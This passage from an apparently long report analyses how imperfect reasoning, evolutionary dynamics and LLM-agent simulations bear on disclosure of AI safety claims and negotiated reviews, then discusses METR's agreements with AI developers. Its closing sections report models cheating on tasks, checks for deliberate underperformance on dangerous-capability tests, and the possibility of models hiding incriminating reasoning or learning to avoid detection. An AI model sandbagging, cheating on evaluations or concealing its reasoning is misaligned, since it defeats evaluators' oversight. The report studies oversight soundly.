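where τ is the average number of steps. Each further step makes greater demands on working memory, so the shares eventually shrink quickly. Camerer and colleagues found that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games. At that value, 22% of people don't think strategically at all, 33% think one step ahead, 25% two, and only 19% three or more. The formula then predicts an average guess of about 27 in Nagel's game with a fraction of a half, which matches the result, although Camerer and colleagues had estimated τ partly from games of this type.

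This suggests that a disclosure rule for safety claims should work even if readers take only one or two steps of reasoning. A rule is probably unrealistic if it relies on readers to work out why the ninth-worst developer would have published.

### Readers who learn too little from silence

A reader can also go wrong by forgetting that other people act on what they know. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to overpay because they overlook what the others' lower bids imply about the item's value.

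A parameter χ (the Greek letter chi), between 0 and 1, measures the mistake. After seeing action a, a player's belief that the other side is of type t is

prior chance of t × [χ + (1 − χ) × P(a | t) / P(a)].

At χ = 0 this is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a belief. At χ = 1 the player learns nothing from the action.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car on offer for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless to both parties or worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows the car's value and will agree to the price only if it is worthless, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer expects a car that the seller is willing to sell to be worth $1,500 × χ, and so buys a worthless one if χ is above two-thirds.

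The same mistake can stop unravelling. In this invented example, AI systems have safety levels from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and a developer wants readers to rate its system as highly as possible. It can prove its level or stay silent. Suppose 60% of readers take silence to mean the average level, 3, while the other 40% reason correctly. If levels 1 and 2 stay silent, the careful readers put a silent system at 1.5, and the average rating is

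0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4.

A developer at level 2 gains by hiding its level, because disclosure would earn it a rating of only 2. A developer at level 3 discloses. Naive readers overrate the level-2 system by one level and the level-1 system by two. Careful readers are right on average, but they also lose information because they cannot tell the two systems apart.

With no naive readers, the level-2 developer would disclose, and only the level-1 developer would gain nothing by disclosing. The level-2 developer still always discloses if fewer than a third of readers are naive, but always hides its results if more than half are. In between, the outcome depends on what careful readers expect. A public notice that a developer has withheld its results could therefore lead the level-2 developer to disclose, if the notice brought the naive share below a third. A silent exit would rule out such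 a notice.

The calculation gives the same result if all readers are partly cursed, with χ = 0.6. After silence, they assign a probability of 32% to each of levels 1 and 2 and 12% to each of the other three, so the average level is again 2.4. Eyster and Rabin found that, with one exception, any χ from just above 0 to 0.6 fitted the experiments they examined better than full rationality did. The exception came from a voting experiment with mock juries, in which six-person juries made the predicted mistake but three-person juries erred in the opposite direction.

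### Developers who miscalculate

In the inspection game, a false claim has an expected payoff of 10 − 50p for the developer, so a developer who calculates perfectly lies only when the detection probability p is below 0.2. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, allowed for people who choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone chooses this way and expects others to do the same. Under the usual version, the logit rule, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to λ times its expected payoff, where λ is the precision of choice. When λ is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfect calculation.

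When an agreement has already fixed p, the developer doesn't need to predict anyone else's behaviour, and the rule becomes

chance of a false claim = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(10 − 50p))).

| Detection probability | Expected gain from lying | Chance of a false claim, λ = 0.5 | Chance of a false claim, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 92% | Over 99% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 22% | 0.7% |
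| 0.32 | −6 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | −10 | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

At a detection probability of p = 0.25, the level that deterred lying in the bargaining example, a developer with a precision of 0.5 still makes a false claim more than a fifth of the time. Even a developer that is not especially dishonest may do this, because it underestimates the chance of exposure or because a manager values the launch more than the company as a whole would. The agreed detection probability therefore needs a safety margin above the level that would only just deter a developer that reasons perfectly.

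The size of the margin depends on how many false claims are tolerable. To keep the share at q,

p = 0.2 + ln((1 − q)/q) / (50λ).

With false claims held to 5% and a precision of 0.5, this gives a p of about 0.32. In the earlier bargaining model, a background threat that lowers the developer's payoff by 6 raises the agreed p to 0.2, but reaching 0.32 takes a threat of about 13. With the heavier penalty of 90, which lowers the standard for a perfect calculator to 0.1, a p of 0.16 would hold false claims to 5%. The margin above the perfect calculator's standard shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06 because each extra point of detection now lowers a liar's expected payoff by more.

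The precision of 0.5 is invented, so these percentages are not forecasts. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that, without further assumptions about people's errors, quantal response can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of simultaneous choices, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory. A margin is needed whenever mistakes become gradually rarer as the loss from them grows, whether or not they follow the logit formula. But a regulator can't use the formula to set the size of the margin without data on how developers behave.

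### Mistakes in the bargaining itself

Imperfect reasoning can also lead the parties to agree on the wrong terms, which the discussion so far has taken as given. Perhaps the easiest mistake is to agree on too narrow a scope. Suppose a review catches half of the serious flaws within its scope. A fully cursed regulator thinks a serious flaw is as likely to lie inside the proposed scope as outside it, so it expects a detection probability of 0.25. But the developer knows where its model is weak and has drawn the scope to exclude most of those areas, so only one flaw in five lies inside and the true detection probability is 0.1. At a precision of 0.5, the chance of a false claim is 92%, while the regulator expected 22%.

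Who proposes the scope may matter. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023) extended cursed equilibrium to games with several stages. Cohen and Li (2022) proposed a version in which players draw inferences from events they observe but neglect what they could learn from hypothetical ones. In Cohen and Li's version, a regulator that sees a developer ask for a narrow scope may well wonder why. A regulator that drafts the narrow scope itself has to imagine which developers would be happiest to accept it, and is more likely to overlook what their acceptance implies. In Eyster and Rabin's original version, the regulator could fail to draw the inference in either case.

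The previous agreement can also have too much influence. Nagel's players repeated the game for four rounds and saw the results after each one. Their choices fell as they started from the last round's average, but their most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps. Negotiators who start from the last contract may behave similarly. Suppose the last contract set p at 0.1, and a new threat of legislation would lead rational parties to agree on 0.25. If the negotiators close only a quarter of the remaining gap each time, they reach 0.14, then 0.17, 0.19 and finally 0.20, so three more models go through reviews that are too weak to deter even a perfect calculator. Anchoring can also protect a strong agreement. If the parties start at 0.25 and the threat then disappears, the next contract lowers p only to 0.21. This gives an evaluator a reason to bargain hard over the first contract, even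 if the first model poses little risk.

Deadlines probably make all of these errors more common, since people have less time to think through each offer. Suppose holding out for better terms is worth 2 more to a regulator than signing now. With a precision of 0.5, it signs anyway 27% of the time. If a launch date two days away cuts its precision to 0.1, it signs 45% of the time. But a deadline can also strengthen the reviewer if the developer needs the review to launch, because delay is then expensive for the developer and gives it more reason to concede. If the developer can launch without a review, only the reviewer is short of time.

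Finally, the parties can't foresee everything the terms will have to cover. Ten terms with three possible settings each can be combined in 59,049 ways, and nobody compares them all. Negotiators are more likely to copy an old contract or settle the terms one at a time, which makes them more likely to overlook how the terms interact. For example, an evaluator may give up testing the model without its safeguards and later win an extra week, without noticing that the week is now worth very little. These problems strengthen the case for the procedure Charnock and colleagues recommend for requesting more access partway through a review, because it leaves some decisions until the parties know more. But the evaluator then has to bargain again, possibly from a weaker position.

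Even generous access is of limited use if the evidence takes too much effort to understand. Yang, Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd*, modelled users who check whether a developer keeps a promise about privacy. The developer can make its algorithm more accurate by protecting privacy less than it promised. The effort each user needs to learn something is proportional to how much uncertainty the information removes, and is greater for those with less expertise or poorer access. Users who need more effort stay closer to their initial beliefs and may miss more violations, which gives the developer more room to break its promise. The difficulty of access is fixed in this model, but the parties to a negotiated review partly decide it, for instance when they settle whether the developer must supply searchable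 logs and someone to explain them.

### Regulators and users who learn by imitation

Evolutionary models assume even less reasoning. People don't work out a best choice at all but copy others who seem to be doing better. A common version is the Fermi rule, under which person A adopts person B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(B's payoff − A's payoff))),

where β measures how strongly people respond to differences in success. At β = 0.1, someone who earns 5 less than a neighbour copies them 62% of the time. In a very large population, modellers often use the replicator equation instead, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average.

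Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, applied this approach to users, AI creators and regulators. Users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system, creators choose whether to pay extra to comply with safety rules, and regulators choose whether to pay to enforce those rules. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt the system. A creator who breaks the rules pays a penalty if the regulator enforces them.

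Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of creators who comply, c the cost of enforcement and v the extra cost of punishing someone. A regulator's gain from doing its job is then

−c − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Regulators who enforce the rules earn less than those who don't, so enforcement dies out, and a harsher penalty for creators makes no difference. In the inspection game a heavier penalty always helped, but there the agreement guaranteed that somebody would inspect.

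Alalawi and colleagues examined two remedies. In one, the government pays regulators a reward R for each unsafe creator they catch. The gain from enforcement becomes

−c + x(1 − y)(R − v).

In one set of simulations, c was 0.5 and R − v was 1.5, so if all users trust AI, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of creators are unsafe. Once enforcement has made most creators comply, regulators have few offenders to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. The simulations sometimes repeated this cycle indefinitely. From other starting points, users never came to trust AI and nobody adopted it.

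The other remedy lets users see each regulator's record and trust only if it is good. A regulator that does nothing then loses its funding F, and the gain from enforcement becomes

−c + Fx + x(1 − y)(R − v).

With funding F = 4 and enforcement cost c = 0.5, a regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing even when every user trusts and every creator already complies, so the cycle can stop. In the simulations, conditional trust led to effective regulation and safe development when enforcement was cheap, but not reliably at c = 5, where the cost exceeds the funding. At that higher cost, if unsafe AI was still of some use to people, conditional trust even reduced adoption, because users turned down systems that would have benefited them.

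This gives public checkability a role it doesn't have in the inspection game. If readers can tell a thorough review from a careless one, the reviewer has a reason to be thorough. A contract that keeps the terms of review confidential weakens that incentive, no matter how good the reviewer's access is.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, had users do the checking and reduced the regulator to a fixed penalty for unsafe development. Users and developers meet repeatedly, and each check reduces the user's payoff. Users can always adopt, never adopt, check every time and leave after a bad experience, or check less once a developer has behaved well for several rounds. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often.

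In the model, occasional checking can make safety more profitable for the developer. A developer earns 4 from each round in which a user adopts its system, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1. Against users who never check, the developer earns 3.5 a round if its system is safe and 3.9 if it isn't. Against users who check and then leave, an unsafe developer sells once in ten rounds and averages 0.39. In the simulations, developers became safe when checking was cheap, despite the small penalty. At a checking cost of 0.5, they cycled between safe and unsafe. At a cost of 1, which is a quarter of the benefit of a safe system, users stopped adopting AI and developers stopped paying for safety.

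Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that people adopt anyway, and safe systems in wide use. The last is stable without checking only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The checking cost at which safety collapses is less certain because it depends on how people learn. When the simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of imitation, most developers stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, and with more experimentation 56% stayed safe at a cost of 2.

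Imitation can also preserve a bad standard. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community that chooses between an AI agent that seeks approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. Once nearly everyone has adopted the self-auditing agent, they don't switch back, even if its audit measures the wrong harms. Poor contract terms might persist in the same way if evaluators copy each other's contracts, although Lewis-Sandy kept the audit fixed and did not study contracts.

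### Models that include a negotiation

The models by Alalawi, Bashir and their colleagues cover compliance and trust, but not negotiation over what a reviewer may see or publish. A recent simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), also leaves out this negotiation. Its regulator responds to incidents at preset thresholds and can commission an audit. The audit slows the developer's research for three rounds, but it is advisory and cannot block a release.

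Two other papers include part of what a model of negotiated review would need. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) analyses who should declare that an AI system meets a standard, who should audit it and who should pay. It proposes sealed audits, in which the auditor commits in advance to the cases it will check but keeps them hidden, so that a developer cannot behave well only on those cases. However, it deals with how to design the rules, not what the parties would agree to. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) does include bargaining, but over how the developer of a general-purpose model and a company that adapts it divide the revenue.

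*Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (2026) seems to be the closest match. It models AI agents that exchange data under privacy rules. The sender and receiver have imperfect information, since data labels may be missing or wrong and the agents may have an outdated version of the rules. An enforcer audits some transfers, and a mediator who knows what both sides want calculates the bargain they would reach. But the parties bargain over which data to transfer, and the enforcer fixes the audit rate before they begin. No published model appears to let imperfect reasoners bargain over the audit itself, so the predictions here about scope, anchoring, deadlines and complexity are extrapolated from models of other situations.

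## Experiments with people and simulations with AI agents

Laboratory experiments can measure how much people infer from silence or from evidence that is hard to read. In a typical experiment, researchers give one person a fact and a reason to hide it, then pay another person to guess it.

### When senders can stay silent

Jin, Luca and Martin ran a game of this kind in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender learned a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the number was. If receivers had treated silence as the worst possible news, unravelling would have led senders to reveal every number except the lowest.

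Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender withheld a number, much as in cursed equilibrium, and senders were right to exploit this.

When players learned the true number after every round, their behaviour moved much closer to full disclosure. Readers of AI safety reports rarely get feedback like this, and may wait years to find out what a developer left out, if they ever do. Their situation is closer to the version of the game without feedback, in which hiding bad news worked.

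### When senders must disclose

A rule could require senders to report. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested what senders do when they have to report the truth but can choose how hard it is to read. The experiment recruited 294 people aged 25 or under, mostly undergraduates, to play 30 rounds. In each round, the software paired players at random, made one of them the sender and drew a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender then chose a report length from 1 to 20. A report of length 1 showed the secret number itself, while a report of length 20 showed 20 numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. As before, receivers earned more for accuracy and senders earned more for high guesses. Players received $5 for turning up, plus a dollar for every 150 points.

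The unravelling argument applies here too. If receivers assumed the worst about long reports, any sender with a number above 1 would choose a short one. But senders chose a length of five or less under half the time. More than 72% of those with a secret number of 1 or 2 chose a length of at least 15, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 chose five or less.

Receivers guessed 1.18 too high on average when the number was 1, and 0.94 too high when it was 2. Part of this is unavoidable, because nobody can guess below 1 and so every mistake about a 1 is too high. Jin and colleagues calculated that receivers who made ordinary arithmetic errors but otherwise reasoned correctly would have overestimated the low numbers in long reports by about 0.71, compared with the actual 0.77. The middle numbers are more revealing, because careful receivers would have guessed slightly too low, since long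 reports usually hide low numbers, but the real receivers guessed slightly too high.

Senders therefore profited from complexity. A sender with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than under full unravelling, on a scale where the lowest possible payoff is zero. Receivers earned 30% to 33% less than they would have if every number had been clear.

This time feedback did not solve the problem, even though both players saw the true number, the report length and the guess after each round. Receivers improved a little. On long reports, the gap between their payoff and the best they could have achieved fell from about 18% in the first ten rounds to about 13% in the last ten. Senders also learned to make reports of low numbers longer and reports of high numbers shorter.

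The players' stated beliefs show why a warning about motives may not be enough. After the last round, players estimated that the numbers behind the longest reports averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so most players were, if anything, too suspicious. Yet during the game, their guesses for those reports had averaged 4.2. Only 12.6% of players believed that long reports hid higher numbers than they did, but 34% of the 160 people who took an arithmetic test overestimated their scores. Jin and colleagues' model of receivers predicted the guesses much better when they added this overconfidence than when they added naivety about senders.

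An invented example shows how overconfidence can mislead a reader who fully understands the developer's motives. Suppose 90 of every 100 very long safety reports describe unsafe systems, and a reader misjudges one system in ten. Nine of the unsafe systems will look safe, and so will nine of the ten safe ones, so a system that looks safe from its very long report has a 50% chance of being safe. A reader who believes they misjudge only one in a hundred would put the chance at 92%.

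In a later experiment by de Clippel and Rozen (2020), described by Jin and colleagues, senders could make receivers count red and blue balls to find the answer, and most senders did. Obscuring the answer was consistent with full rationality, because a sender's choice took effect only with some probability, so even senders with good news could end up with an obscure message. Other researchers have added competition between senders, consultation among receivers, and vague but truthful messages. The experimenters set the rules in all these games, so the results don't show what would happen if the sender and receiver first had to agree on a format.

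### Whether experts would do better

Professional evaluators would probably reason better than students with the available evidence. Anyone with a spreadsheet could have added up the 20 numbers, and a technical reviewer can write software to search a company's logs. But expertise cannot replace evidence that the terms of review rule out, such as tests without safeguards.

Experts can be overconfident too. Jin and colleagues cite research in which people overrated themselves more on harder tasks. A reviewer who overestimates how quickly they can make sense of raw files may negotiate hard for the files and forget to ask for a search tool, or for an engineer who can explain them. Jin and colleagues suggest a similar test in which players could pay for a calculator, which they expect overconfident players to undervalue.

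Complex evidence may help an applicant even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. In a model by Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), which Jin and colleagues summarise, a certifier has to work through evidence before approving a product. Even an applicant with a good product may complicate its evidence, because this can lead the certifier to lower its standard. The final readers of a safety claim are often customers or legislators, who may have no more expertise than the students.

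Regulators and companies differ from the players in other ways. They have lawyers, who can notice what a document leaves out, but the company's lawyers can also word it to hide the omission. The players met anonymously and changed partners, so a receiver could not punish a sender later for a confusing report. A regulator that deals repeatedly with one developer can refuse that developer's next confusing report. Larger stakes give people a reason to take more care, but they may still choose badly. Jin and colleagues cite a study of 23,894 employees choosing a health plan at a US firm. Most chose a plan that was worse than another on offer, and spent an extra amount equal to 24% of their premiums as a result.

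Companies also have reasons for complexity that the experiment deliberately removed. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, conclude that managers use complex reports sometimes to hide bad news and sometimes to give investors more information, and that complexity does not consistently rise as a firm's performance gets worse. A long safety report is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous model. The laboratory results give good reason to expect that a developer free to choose the format will sometimes bury a bad result, but they don't show how often a professional evaluator would miss it.

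### A simulated trader and risk manager

Language models are much cheaper to recruit than people, and researchers have begun to use them as players. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both roles in a simulated trading firm. The trader knows a proposed trade's purpose and risk, and the risk manager approves or rejects the trade. In one version, the manager sees only the proposal. In the other, the trader adds a short explanation and checkable claims of up to four types: the trade's purpose, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the trader is. The manager audits with probability q, comparing some or all of the claims with the truth.

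Each setting covered 200 trades and was repeated with five random seeds. About half the trades were "ambiguous", meaning they complied with the limits but came within 8% of them. Without claims, the manager approved about 9% of these when q was 0 and none when q was 1. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every value of q, and fewer than 1% of the trades it approved broke the rules.

This is weaker support for asking developers to make precise claims than it seems. The manager was following a rule to reject unclear proposals without claims unless their figures were comfortably within the limits, so the low approval rate mostly reflects that rule. And since every ambiguous trade complied with the limits, the high approval rate doesn't show that the manager could tell a trade just inside a limit from one just outside it.

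It is also doubtful that audits kept the traders honest. If a trader gains V from an approved bad trade and loses L when an audit exposes it, deterring lies requires a detection probability of at least V/(V + L), as in the inspection game. This ignores the small cost of writing explanations. Bańka and Chudziak tried three combinations with q at 0.3, so the detection probability could not exceed 0.3.

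| Gain V | Penalty L | Detection probability needed to deter | Approved trades that broke the rules | Ambiguous trades approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0% | 96% |

In the first two rows, lying should have been advantageous, but bad approvals stayed close to zero. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1's training or its instructions made it fairly honest, which a company under commercial pressure may not be. Bańka and Chudziak write that when temptation was high, traders were more deceptive without audits, but their figures for high temptation come from runs with audits.

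Bańka and Chudziak also varied how many claims each audit checked, again with q at 0.3. Bad approvals were 0.6% with one claim checked, 1.2% with two and 1.0% with all four, and they conclude that random spot checks can deter about as well as full audits. That would help a reviewer with little time. But none of the one-claim audits failed, while 22% of the two-claim audits did. If the traders had reported in the same way in both cases, at least 11% of the one-claim audits should have failed. Perhaps some checks compare two claims and cannot run on one alone. The traders may also have been more honest under the weaker audit, but that would be odd.

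The simulation shows that a reviewer who rejects unsupported claims can approve much more once the other side supplies claims of an agreed type. The experimenters chose the claim types and the audit rate, every audit revealed the truth, and each trade was a one-off. A developer and a regulator would argue about the claim types, the audit rate, and whether an audit had really found a violation.

### Language models as developers, regulators and users

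In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game that Alalawi and colleagues had analysed with evolutionary models. Three copies of the same model played a user, a developer and a regulator, and could not communicate. Each player gained 4 if the user adopted a safe system. The developer lost 0.5 by making its system safe and 1.5 if it was fined for an unsafe one. Enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5, and catching an unsafe developer earned it a reward of varying size. An unsafe system gave the user a payoff of either 0.8 or −0.4.

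| Single-round game | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot see the regulator's record | Usually trust, with unsafe systems and no enforcement | Mostly no trust, frequent enforcement, mixed safety | Similar to GPT-4o if enforcement is cheap; mostly trust, safety and enforcement if it is expensive |
| Users trust only a regulator with a good record; cheap enforcement | Trust, safety and enforcement | As predicted | No trust, unsafe systems, no enforcement |
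| The same, with expensive enforcement | No trust, unsafe systems, no enforcement | More trust, safety and enforcement than predicted | As predicted |

Conditional trust, the remedy that looked most promising in the evolutionary analysis, helped with GPT-4o but destroyed trust with Mistral Large. Some of GPT-4o's choices also make little sense for a player who cares only about payoffs. When enforcement costs 5 and the developer is already complying, a regulator that enforces gets 4 − 5 = −1, while one that does nothing gets zero.

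Real regulators deal with the same companies repeatedly, so the ten-round version should be more realistic. Theories of repeated games suggest that cooperation becomes easier when players can respond to each other's past behaviour. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less as the game went on, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models' choices may reflect both the payoffs and the attitudes to regulators and AI companies in their training data.

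A companion study, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a fourth player, a commentator who advises users whether to adopt a system. The commentator can pay to investigate the developer or the regulator, or can give advice without investigating. Suppose users follow the advice, a correct recommendation earns the commentator b, a wrong one costs it w, and careless advice is wrong with probability p. Investigating then pays if its cost is below

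p(b + w).

For example, if careless advice is wrong half the time, b is 4 and w is 2, an investigation is worthwhile at any cost below 3. It is never worthwhile if users ignore the advice. Confidential review terms would presumably raise the cost of investigating, so they could discourage outside scrutiny even when nothing forbids it.

Balabanova and colleagues studied this game with evolutionary models and with single-round games between copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large. With both methods, they found that safe development and effective regulation emerged under some conditions. They conclude that good governance depends on managing the costs and incentives of high-quality commentary. But in their game, investigating always leads to correct advice. A journalist who investigates using a redacted report may still give wrong advice, and a company's lawyers may make investigating expensive.

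### Secret tests in a simulated market

Reviewers sometimes keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates the effect of this secrecy in a market with six AI companies, 13 benchmarks (standard tests whose scores buyers compare) and 51 customer groups over 40 rounds. The researchers ran each condition 50 times with the companies following simple rules and 10 times with a language model making the companies' decisions. They measured the gap between a system's score and how well it served the customers whose needs the test most closely matched.

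Making all the tests private narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks when language models made the decisions, and on 9 when simple rules did. With language models, it widened the gap on the tests of instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but the private version gave more credit for general reasoning. The companies had invested heavily in general reasoning, so scores rose without the systems becoming more useful to clinicians. The researchers assigned the weights that produced this result, so it is not evidence about any real clinical test. But it shows that when a reviewer wins the right to keep a test secret, the secret questions may measure something other than the safety claim, and outsiders will find that hard to notice.

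The same paper proposes an experiment much closer to negotiated review, in which a developer would commit to future safety spending and a regulator would later check and penalise a broken promise. It could be used to study the UK's agreements on testing before deployment and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The researchers have described but not run this experiment and another on transparency mandates. They did run a small comparison on evaluators' conflicts of interest, in which the effect on market concentration reversed when language models rather than simple rules made the decisions.

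### Whether simulated negotiators bargain as theory predicts

None of these simulations has the players bargain over terms, but language models can be made to. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compares the bargaining of two small Llama models from Meta with the predictions of mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome.

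In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent valued them the other way round. Their combined value reaches its maximum of 400 when each takes all of the good it prefers. An equal split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the agents negotiated freely and reached a deal, they achieved about 75% to 76% of the maximum on average, roughly the same as an equal split. A fixed format for offers raised this to between 76% and 84%, depending on the model and on whether software checked each message against the rules.

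Much of the possible gain from a review agreement comes from trades of this kind. A developer may care most about secrecy, for example, and an evaluator about access to records. Agents that tend to split every issue equally would miss such trades, so a simulation that used them might wrongly suggest that the two sides have little to gain from bargaining.

The second task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. With both models, the right bidder won in all 30 trials. But the winner bid its exact value every time with one model and only once with the other, a difference that the outcomes alone would not have shown. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts.

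Software errors also distorted some of the measurements. Albayaydh and Zhao read through three apparent failures to reach a deal and found that the agents had agreed in two of them, but the software had failed to detect it. Another error had made one model's bids look less truthful than they were.

Stronger models would probably do better on all three tasks, but closer agreement with theory would not make them better stand-ins for people. Nagel's players departed from theory in fairly regular ways, so a model with one or two steps of reasoning could predict their guesses. The language models' departures changed with the model, the number of rounds and the format of the offers. Researchers would need to check a simulation of a regulator negotiating with a developer against records of real negotiations before they could learn much about either from it, and confidential contracts make those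 records hard to obtain.

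## Agreements between AI companies and independent evaluators

METR's agreements with AI companies are the best public record of how negotiations over review turn out, because METR publishes at least an outline of its terms. METR lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with the models' developers (OpenAI, Anthropic or both). The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

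METR (2025) also set out a plan to assess whole companies. It would periodically examine each developer for the risk that people lose control of its AI systems, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first assessment, a pilot with four companies, began in February 2026. Developers often use their best models internally well before they sell them, if they ever do, so a review timed to a launch can come too late. Periodic reviews also avoid the pressure of a launch deadline, which can lead either side to accept poor terms.

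The table compares METR's main engagements since August 2025. METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment. It assessed companies as a whole in the four-company pilot and the study of Anthropic's research speed. For Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, it examined the company's written argument about models that customers were already using.

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Anthropic's sabotage risk reports (October 2025, March 2026) | Four-company pilot (February to March 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Anthropic's research speed (November 2026) |
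|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Model, its written reasoning, answers to a checklist | Unredacted reports and other internal material | Best internal models, their reasoning, company information | Two versions of the model, their reasoning, company answers | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no unreleased models |
| Time | Before release, with an interim report six days ahead | After release | Four weeks | Before release | Eleven weeks |
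| Who approved publication | OpenAI | – | METR; companies approved only the use of their non-public information | OpenAI | METR, subject to redactions |
| Exit right | OpenAI could withhold approval | – | Silent, until a company approved disclosures | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | – |
| Redaction right | Through OpenAI's approval | Anthropic redacted its own reports, and METR saw the full text | Any non-public information about the company | Through OpenAI's approval | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |
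| What the reviewer could check | Abilities, and signs of deliberate underperformance | Whether the evidence supported Anthropic's case | What internal agents could do and, in part, how companies monitored them | Abilities, but only roughly | The rate of improvement and, less surely, its causes |
| What the public could check | Abilities of the released model | The published part of the argument | Claims based on public models and literature | Abilities of the released model | The trend in scores of released models |

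A dash marks a term that METR's summaries do not mention.

### Reviews of a single model

METR had relatively little time to evaluate OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and used only simple agent software. Its GPT-5 review four months later considered whether the model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Scores alone would not reveal this, even with more time. METR used AI to search GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The search also found many cases of cheating.

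A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which outsiders can't check because they can't see the training. OpenAI answered questions of this kind in the assurance checklist, so METR's verdict depended partly on the company's word. A checklist still has some value because a former employee could expose a false answer to a specific question, whereas a developer that isn't asked can just keep quiet.

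According to Sato, OpenAI's redactions included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with the company on August 1, six days before the release. The extracts would have helped other researchers judge for themselves whether the model was trying.

OpenAI supplied more for GPT-5.6 Sol, giving METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting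 it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level of self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, partly because of the long-term trend in AI and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Although METR had access to the model, its own tests were inconclusive, so it had to rely on evidence from the company under review.

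OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal trade secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the inspection game, a developer that can hide the verdict has much less to lose from a false claim. OpenAI's right to block conclusions can have this effect even if the company never uses it, provided it expects that it could after a very bad result.

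METR drew some reassurance from misbehaviour that OpenAI had itself detected and reported, since a company that catches minor misconduct would probably notice something worse. METR also pointed out that this inference could fail, because later models that appear to misbehave less often may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. Reviewers can't tell which from a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

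### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

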